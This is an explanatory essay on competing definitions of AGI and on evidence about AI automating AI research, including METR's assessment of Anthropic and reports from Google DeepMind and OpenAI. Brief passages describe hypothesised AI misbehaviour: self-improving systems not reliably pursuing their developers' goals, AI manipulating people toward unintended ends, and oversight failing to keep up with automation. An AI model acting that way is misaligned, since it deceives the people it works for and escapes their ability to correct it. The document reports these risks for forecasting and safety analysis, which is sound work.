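# Competing Definitions of AGI: AI Research, Science, All Cognitive Work, or All Work

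## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability, but the people who forecast, build and regulate AI mean different things by the term. Some use it for a system that can do AI research by itself. Others require a system that can do any science that doesn't need a body, any job that a person can do at a computer, or any job at all, including physical labour. Two people can therefore agree on what a system can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived with its model Astra, George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that it had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, and that today's systems still lack essential faculties that others require.

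### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on how nanotechnology and AI could set off a new arms race. He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, use general knowledge to solve problems, and could replace people in almost any industrial or military work that requires thought. His examples included running a mine and planning a battle.

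The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel's working title was "Real AI", but he thought it too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel adds that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He and Pennachin had decided against "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

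The word "general" distinguished AGI from "narrow" AI such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that researchers adopted the term to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, 2024). But Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" aimed at colleagues with more limited projects, some of which later helped to advance machine intelligence.

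### The choices inside a definition

Contrasting AGI with chess computers doesn't specify how capable a system must be or at which tasks. Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds at least three unstated parameters in a typical definition, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Anyone applying the definition to a real system has to specify these and a few others.

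Definitions of AGI differ most in which tasks they include. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Common definitions later dropped physical tasks. According to Mitchell, this was because it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that such a system is not really general, since "cognitive" seems to exclude locomotion and other physical tasks. This is a fair point about the word "general", but it doesn't show which set of tasks is more useful to track.

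A definition also has to specify how many of the tasks a system must be able to do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that this wording leaves unclear both which tasks qualify and what "most" means. It could mean most tasks, most hours worked or most of the value produced, and a system that took over a few highly paid professions would account for a much larger share of the value than of the hours. "Virtually all" is hardly more precise. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that people can read such phrases "in massively different ways".

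The comparison group matters just as much. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with one well-educated adult and expressly rejects a comparison with the combined skills of all such adults. Forecasters who use the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) require a system to perform at least as well as the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. Nobody is a leading cardiologist, tax lawyer and chip designer at once, so such a system would far exceed any individual.

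*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares systems with several groups of people rather than one. Its grades run from "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than everyone. It doesn't specify which tasks to test or how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scheme treats generality as either present or absent. They propose five levels of breadth instead.

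*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no mathematical meaning, because nobody has specified the tasks, the method for combining different abilities, or the resources available to each side. This is a good argument against using the phrase by itself, but a much weaker one against a definition that specifies all three.

A definition of AGI also has to specify resources, because a system can match human ability and still be too expensive to matter. A program that translated as well as a professional but cost ten times as much would pass a test of ability but replace nobody. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions that list tasks for counting what a system produces and ignoring what it consumes. Speed can also work in a system's favour. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do on his own, only faster. Whether that counts as surpassing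 him depends on whether the definition includes speed.

OpenAI's definition requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which many other definitions do not. A model may draft each part of a legal brief well when a lawyer divides up the job and checks the results, yet fail when it has to take the case from the client's first letter to the filing on its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes autonomy by requiring AGI to complete long projects. Its briefing *AGI* reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, "including complex, months-long projects". Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale and do not require it for AGI.

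Surveys of AI researchers tend to use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in place of AGI, but its definition has changed. In a 2016 paper, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as machines that can practise most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In more recent surveys, it means unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two definitions differ in the range of work covered, the level of performance required, and whether cost matters.

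### Capability, deployment, transformation

People who agree on all of this can still mean different things when they say AGI has "arrived". Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability begins when a system with the required ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment follows when companies build that ability into widely used products and workflows. Transformation begins when the technology measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

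Nobody knows how long the gaps between the stages would be. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. But a company could also keep a finished system to itself for legal or strategic reasons. Which stage to watch depends on the purpose. A dangerous ability can do harm before it is on sale, so Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capability, while labour and education policy can wait for economic effects.

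Some definitions cover more than one stage. Cotra proposes forecasting self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, power supply and robots, could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. An AI that could run the power grid would not qualify if people had never put it in charge of the grid. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, and so considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. Anyone who doubts that expectation disagrees with Cotra about the future, and redefining AGI would not resolve the disagreement.

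### Four nested sets of tasks

A definition of AGI sets a threshold, the level of ability at which AGI has arrived. Most definitions, when sorted by the tasks they cover, fall near one of four thresholds.

| Threshold | What a system must be able to do | A task outside the set |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The research and engineering that produces better AI | Working out the structure of a protein |
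| Non-embodied science | Theory, computation, analysis and the design of experiments, in every field | Negotiating a contract |
| Cognitive work | Any work that a person could do remotely at a computer | Repairing a roof |
| All work | Everything above, and physical labour | None |

Different communities favour different rows. People who worry about runaway progress tend to use AI research as the threshold, because a system that improves AI could shorten the path to everything else. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, has treated autonomous AI research as a capability that calls for stronger precautions. People interested mainly in discovery tend to choose science, among them the nonprofit FutureHouse, which set out to build an "AI scientist". Sarma and colleagues describe this kind of definition as including carrying out experiments, so the non-embodied version is narrower and stops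 at designing them. Google DeepMind and many forecasters usually mean cognitive work. People who study automation and the labour market more often mean all work, and Gubrud's original wording comes close to that. OpenAI's charter is harder to place, since "economically valuable work" includes physical labour, but a system might be able to do "most" of it without doing any physical labour.

This way of sorting definitions is convenient but has no official standing. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* divides the same literature differently, into four families based on breadth of tasks, transfer of learning to new tasks, a list of component capabilities, or an underlying mechanism. All four thresholds in the table would belong to the family based on breadth.

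This sorting is useful because the sets are nested. AI research (R) is part of non-embodied science (S), since its experiments run on computers. Non-embodied science is part of cognitive work (C), which is part of all work (W), so R ⊂ S ⊂ C ⊂ W. If each definition requires *all* the tasks in its set, and the comparison group, cost, speed, autonomy and stage are held fixed, then a system that meets a broader definition also meets every narrower one. For example, if the set P of tasks at which a system succeeds contains W, it must also contain C, S and R.

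The same order constrains forecasts. Someone who gives AI a 50 per cent chance of doing all cognitive work by a certain year has to give it at least a 50 per cent chance of doing all AI research by then. The four dates could still fall within a month of each other or be spread over decades.

Holding the other choices fixed is a serious restriction. A system that equals the typical worker in every cognitive job would meet a definition of AGI that uses typical workers as its standard, but it might fall short of an AI-research definition that compares it with the best researchers.

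Once "most" replaces "all", meeting a broader definition no longer guarantees meeting a narrower one. If ten of 1,000 cognitive jobs are in AI research, a system that beats humans at 900 of the jobs passes "most cognitive work" but may fail at all ten in AI research. If a system passes a share q of cognitive work, and AI research makes up a share r of that work, the system is guaranteed to pass only a fraction 1 − (1 − q)/r of AI research, or none if that expression is zero or negative. With r at 1 per cent, a pass rate of 99 per cent guarantees no success at AI research, and the rate must exceed 99.5 per cent to guarantee success at most of it.

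This matters because real systems are much better at some tasks than others. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, full marks for mathematics, reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

### Definitions outside the ordering

Some definitions do not depend on a set of tasks in this way and have no place in the sequence. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", as quoted in the jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)*. His measure accounts for what was built into a system, how much experience it has had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new task. If two systems did the same jobs equally well, one after reading most of the internet and the other after a short apprenticeship, Chollet would rate the second far higher.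 A system could therefore pass all four thresholds and still score poorly on his measure, and an excellent learner that nobody had yet trained would pass none of them. Aguilera Briones concludes that Chollet's measure and the performance-based ones are different quantities, which seems right. The difficulty with definitions of this type is saying what counts as learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, for example, asks whether a model that picks up a task from its prompt has learned it.

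None of the four thresholds requires consciousness, and Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems need not be "conscious". But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. The philanthropic funder Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, proposed a similar test when he equated AGI with 10 per cent growth in the world economy. Karnofsky deliberately left room for systems that lack many human abilities, so a fairly narrow AI could be transformative. Because his definition depends on effects, an AI that could do every job in the world would not qualify until people put it to work.

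## AGI as AI that can do AI research

AI research automation is the narrowest of the four thresholds, the point where AI does the research and engineering that produces better AI, with little or no human help. It gets the most attention from forecasters, notably Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Why forecasters watch AI research

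An AI that can take over AI research may change how soon AI can do other work, such as law. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that two sectors are likely to set the pace for all the others: AI research, and the production of the chips, factories and power plants that AI needs. Once AI contributes more to AI research than people do, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Cotra expects the resulting systems to learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and make chips. Whether the gains would compound like this is an open question, but even a moderate chance is a reason to want early warning.

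Supporters also expect AI to be able to do AI research before it can do the broader sets of tasks. The four sets are nested, so this ability can't arrive later than the others if all are held to the same standard. It may well arrive sooner, because AI research happens on computers, many of its results are easy to score, and AI companies are trying hard to automate it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher.

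The public might not notice when AI becomes able to do AI research, because a company can use a new model for its own research long before selling access to it, and employment figures would not reflect the change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give other reasons for urgency in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast. They think AI companies are not on track to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that using it to build its own successors would leave people "in an extremely bad position". They want the industry to pause or slow down before that point.

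### How to tell when AI has taken over the research

The AI Futures Project uses separate milestones for coding and for research as a whole. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, a company has roughly reached the research milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

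Cotra's test for "full automation of AI R&D" (research and development) is whether the leading AI company's rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would drop by less than 25 per cent if it fired all its technical staff. Cotra calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and notes that a different number would make the milestone more or less extreme.

All of these definitions involve imagining a company without its people or without its AI. Cotra has generalised the idea into three grades of automation that could apply to any sector. The lowest is *adequacy*, when machines alone can make at least some progress. No major sector has reached it. If people stopped farming, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and nothing would be harvested. At *parity*, losing the machines would slow the sector more than losing all the humans. At *supremacy*, removing the humans would raise output. Chess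 has already reached supremacy, since a player paired with a chess program can avoid losing to another program only by deferring to their own program on every move.

The two losses don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without modern machinery. Machines can therefore be nearly indispensable in a sector even if they could produce nothing there without people.

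Suppose a company progresses at a rate of 1.0 with its researchers and AI together, 0.4 with the researchers alone and 0.5 with the AI alone. Losing the AI would reduce its progress by 60 per cent and losing the researchers would reduce it by 50 per cent, so the company has reached parity. But it fails Cotra's test, which allows a reduction of less than 25 per cent.

| Test | What AI alone must do | Result for AI alone at 0.5 |
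|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Make some progress | Pass |
| Parity | Beat the company's staff working without AI (0.4) | Pass |
| Cotra's 25% test | Keep more than three-quarters of the joint rate (0.75) | Fail |
| Supremacy | Beat staff and AI working together (1.0) | Fail |
| SAR | Beat the world's best human researchers working without AI | Not enough information |

The example doesn't show whether the company has reached SAR, because the 0.4 describes its own staff. The AI would outperform the best researchers in the world if they made progress at 0.45 in the staff's place, but not if they made progress at 0.6. The two would be equal if the best researchers were 25 per cent more productive than the present team. Applying the definition also requires deciding how large this ideal team is, how much computing power it gets, and whether the company's preference takes account of salaries. Nor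 does the example show whether the company has reached AC, since the figures don't separate coding from the rest of the research.

Cotra describes the 25% test as somewhat more demanding than parity, which is right only if AI already contributes a good deal. Suppose the staff alone could work at 0.9 of their combined pace with the AI, and the AI alone at 0.8. Firing the staff would slow research by 20 per cent, which passes the test, but losing the AI would slow it by only 10 per cent, which falls short of parity. Passing the 25% test guarantees parity only if the staff alone could work at 0.75 of the combined pace or less, which means that AI has already raised the pace by at least a third.

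### METR's study of Anthropic

No company is going to dismiss its researchers to test whether AI can do their work, so the evidence is indirect. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

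Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

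The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because, as Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its analysis, for instance by changing its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, it got estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger.

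METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the *current* acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but stressed how uncertain this was. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

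Readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and said that this material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. The guess still deserves some weight, partly because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

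### Faster progress and faster researchers

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues convert METR's results into a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress due to AI. This figure follows if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would then be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, and 2.0 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

That is a much larger effect than making the staff 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.) The argument depends on how forecasters measure progress, which is often in "effective compute". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines growth in effective compute as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match a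 later model if they had only an earlier model's algorithms and about three months to adapt. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

Effective compute therefore grows through better algorithms and more training compute, and faster researchers directly affect only the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. A 1.7-fold speed-up in total growth raises it to 3.4 units. If training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute 2.4, so algorithmic progress must be 2.4 times as fast as before.

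Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast takes about 5.8 (2.4²) times as much research labour. If algorithms accounted for two-thirds of earlier growth instead of half, the same overall speed-up takes about 4.2 times as much. So on these assumptions, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires researchers who are roughly four to six times as productive. Making them 1.7 times as productive would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.3 (the square root of 1.7) and overall progress by only 15 to 20 per cent.

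Greenblatt's estimates fit this conversion well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI had made AI research labour 1.7 times as productive. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Greenblatt changed position.

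Diminishing returns raise the requirement further. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. Cotra roughly guesses that for progress to have fully doubled, Anthropic's researchers would now have to be working about ten times as fast, as if each had ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because ten people don't get ten times as much done in an hour as one person.

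Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of gain "serial labor acceleration". A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be equally happy to give up its AI and instead have technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour without burning out. The post doubts that Anthropic had reached that level, despite its staff's survey responses, and adds that believing it had would mean expecting powerful AI much sooner.

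By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting in informal Slack polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to ten. But the agreement is weak support for either number, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and the calculation is sensitive to small changes. If each source of growth used to contribute equally and AI caused all of the acceleration, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 implies a labour speed-up of about 2.6 to 25, even before accounting for diminishing returns. An employee's impression can also be accurate but a poor measure of the company's overall speed-up, since an experiment that takes an hour to set up may have to wait a week for computing time.

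Counts of code are more objective but have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated in August that a company would need roughly a 20-fold speed-up in coding to reach AC, and that the speed-up was then twofold.

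These figures give a rough idea of how far Anthropic is from the thresholds. If its staff would work at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, and the company now works at 2.0 times that pace, the staff alone would achieve about 0.6 of the present rate, possibly less because the remaining ideas are harder. AI alone would have to exceed about 0.6 of the present rate for parity and 0.75 for Cotra's test. There is little sign that it could. METR reported that AI could not yet achieve much by itself in the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra judged that a lab staffed only by AI agents would probably grind to a halt within weeks.

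A company can double its pace while still depending on its people. In May, METR (2026) criticised the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. For anyone who cares about this threshold because it affects the pace of progress, the speed-up is worth tracking directly, whether or not AI could run the lab alone.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

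Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company found that AI was automating some components of the research but that humans remained involved. Google has set two warning levels, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it, and FutureSearch (2026) notes that the company listed both as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon.

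On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also credited the approach with speeding up the lab's launches, which included four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but did not claim that the process runs by itself.

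The two statements are partly compatible. AI could speed up several parts of the work without making the whole process much faster if another part, such as a long training run, still takes as long as before. Four variants of one generation in five weeks also represent less progress than four new generations would. It is harder to see how self-improvement could be a major factor in the lab's gains without accelerating them, unless other sources of progress had slowed or the situation changed after October. The safety report addresses the question more directly than the interview, but both come from the company, which has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in the press.

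Google's October finding and METR's can both be right, because laboratories can differ in how good their internal models are and how heavily they use them. Cotra's test applies to whichever company is in the lead, so a slower competitor doesn't affect whether anyone has passed it.

OpenAI reported more limited progress in September, saying it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of activity. In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which covers where its agents' performance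 remains uneven.

### Whether the ability is general

One objection to calling this AGI is that AI research is only one profession. A system could excel at it and still be unable to negotiate a contract or treat a patient. The AI Futures Project seems to agree, since it uses "AGI" in its forecast charts for the much broader Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and keeps separate names for AC and SAR.

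AI research involves more than coding. Researchers also choose problems, design experiments, decide how to divide scarce computing power and work out why a result came out wrong. A system that did all this well would have fairly broad abilities, but they would still be those of a researcher in one field. The objection therefore holds against the name "AGI", though it doesn't weaken the reasons for watching AI research. "AI research automation" is a better label because it doesn't lead people to expect a machine that can do every job.

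### What outsiders can see

People outside the companies may also be unable to tell when AI reaches this threshold. Even the company could fail to notice when its AI reaches adequacy because, as Cotra points out, nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that were only just capable of it. SAR and the 25% test depend on what would happen if a company lost its staff, which no one can observe directly.

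Anthropic's public models give an incomplete picture of its progress. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at those models could reasonably see one jump, when the company introduced Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading doesn't hold once unreleased models are included. Announcement dates can also mislead, because Anthropic's employees may have been using a model for some time before the public learns of it.

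Anthropic's public disclosures were less informative than its internal estimates. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, considered this more likely too high than too low, and allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this in November.

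Supporters of the threshold can fairly reply that secrecy makes it more important to watch. If a dangerous ability is likely to appear first inside a company, switching to a definition that outsiders can check easily would only delay the warning. But outsiders would still lack the evidence to tell whether the threshold had been met, and staff surveys are a poor substitute for access. METR's May review found that Anthropic's employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

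Regular measurement would help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to track how far companies have automated their research and the effects, including whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work and whether human oversight can keep up. METR's visit to Anthropic shows that outside evaluators can learn a lot, but also how much depends on the company's consent. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the visit it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

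### Whether benchmarks miss research judgement

The most serious doubt is how far the results carry over to wider, real-world ability. METR itself is uncertain about this, and much of its data comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. News coverage easily loses this qualification. AP (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The tests are also becoming less informative, since Anthropic's models now score near the top of many of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their 20 November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

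AECI measures the models that Anthropic's research produces, not how well AI does research. If the scores are rising twice as fast, that is a real acceleration on those tasks, even if people supplied every good idea and AI only wrote the code. But because the scores could rise that way, they can't show that AI has the judgement to do research without people, which SAR requires.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of this ability by Epoch AI, in which AI agents try to discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. The paper's technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Recent leading models achieved at most 15 per cent of its performance gain, although they ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing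 time. These are early results from a single comparison, and the comparison is hard because most human research projects achieve less than a published success. The results are still difficult to reconcile with the idea that AI is close to running a laboratory.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project include judgement in their models, under the name "research taste". When Lifland, Halstead and colleagues adjusted their model to fit a 1.7-fold speed-up, it typically had AI already matching a median researcher's taste in September 2026. They inferred this from the pace of progress and did not test it. Epoch AI's result gives some reason to think that the speed-up came from something else, such as running the many small experiments that researchers used to skip.

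Trying more ideas can partly make up for choosing them badly, but only when each experiment takes little compute. A company can't test fifty designs for its largest training run, so someone has to pick one. Cotra's 25% test could miss poor decisions about what to build, because it measures progress on "relevant benchmarks", and AI that was good at raising scores might pass anyway. SAR is less likely to miss them, because a company deciding whether to depend on AI alone would have to consider those decisions too.

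## AGI as AI that can do science without a body

The second threshold, non-embodied science, extends the requirement from AI research to every science, but covers only the work a researcher could do through a computer. This includes designing an experiment but not carrying it out by hand.

### Why discovery is an attractive test

Supporters of this threshold expect AI to do the most good in science. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that biology is probably the field where progress could most directly improve human life. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new tools, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, and he thinks they could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers.

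Holden Karnofsky warns in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) that AI able to automate science could also lead to bioweapons or robot armies capable of wiping out humanity. People might use these weapons for their own purposes, or AI systems might manipulate people into helping with goals the systems' designers never intended. Karnofsky's hopes and fears both depend on the idea that progress is slow because human minds are scarce, a limit that AI systems able to copy themselves would remove.

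Discovery is also harder to fake than an exam score. A model can do well in an exam because it saw similar questions in training, but its training data can't contain the answer to a problem that no one has solved. However, a supposedly new result may turn out to be in an old paper, and an experimental finding may not hold up when another laboratory repeats the experiment. A single success may also reflect a lucky choice of problem, so most versions of this threshold require more than one success.

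### Four versions of the threshold

Karnofsky's version is PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It means AI that could take over essentially "all of the human activities" by which science and technology advance. PASTA could be a collection of systems, with some writing papers, others looking for errors and "manager" AIs dividing up the work. Karnofsky proposed it partly to avoid the unwanted associations of the term AGI.

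Taken literally, "all of the human activities" includes running experiments. But Karnofsky's examples of what such a system would do include downloading papers, writing instructions for new experiments and designing manufacturing processes, and he does not specify who or what would carry out the instructions. In a later post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, he treats an AI that can propose experiments but not run them as falling short, so PASTA is broader than non-embodied science.

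Amodei, who dislikes the term AGI, describes "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can work alone for days or weeks, using every tool a remote worker has. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Amodei compares it to a "virtual biologist" who tells people which experiments to run, as a principal investigator does with graduate students. Existing machines and human staff do the physical work. Of the four definitions, this is the closest to science without a body, although Amodei also expects the model to write extremely good novels.

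Hiroaki Kitano's *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) sets the goal of building AI scientists that can autonomously make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. The prize only symbolizes the level of discovery, and Kitano wants a continuous flow of such discoveries rather than a single breakthrough. The system must also choose its research topics well and explain the value and reasoning of its findings to people. Kitano considers fast, precise and cheap automated laboratories mandatory, so robots would do the physical work. He wants these laboratories to test enormous numbers of hypotheses, including many that a scientist would consider too unpromising to try.

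Demis Hassabis suggests a test that involves no laboratory. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him giving the year as 1911 and adding that a system that could do this would be AGI. He is stricter in the conversation with Manyika, where he would want to see several inventions of this kind before even considering a system a candidate, and would then want it tested exhaustively for gaps.

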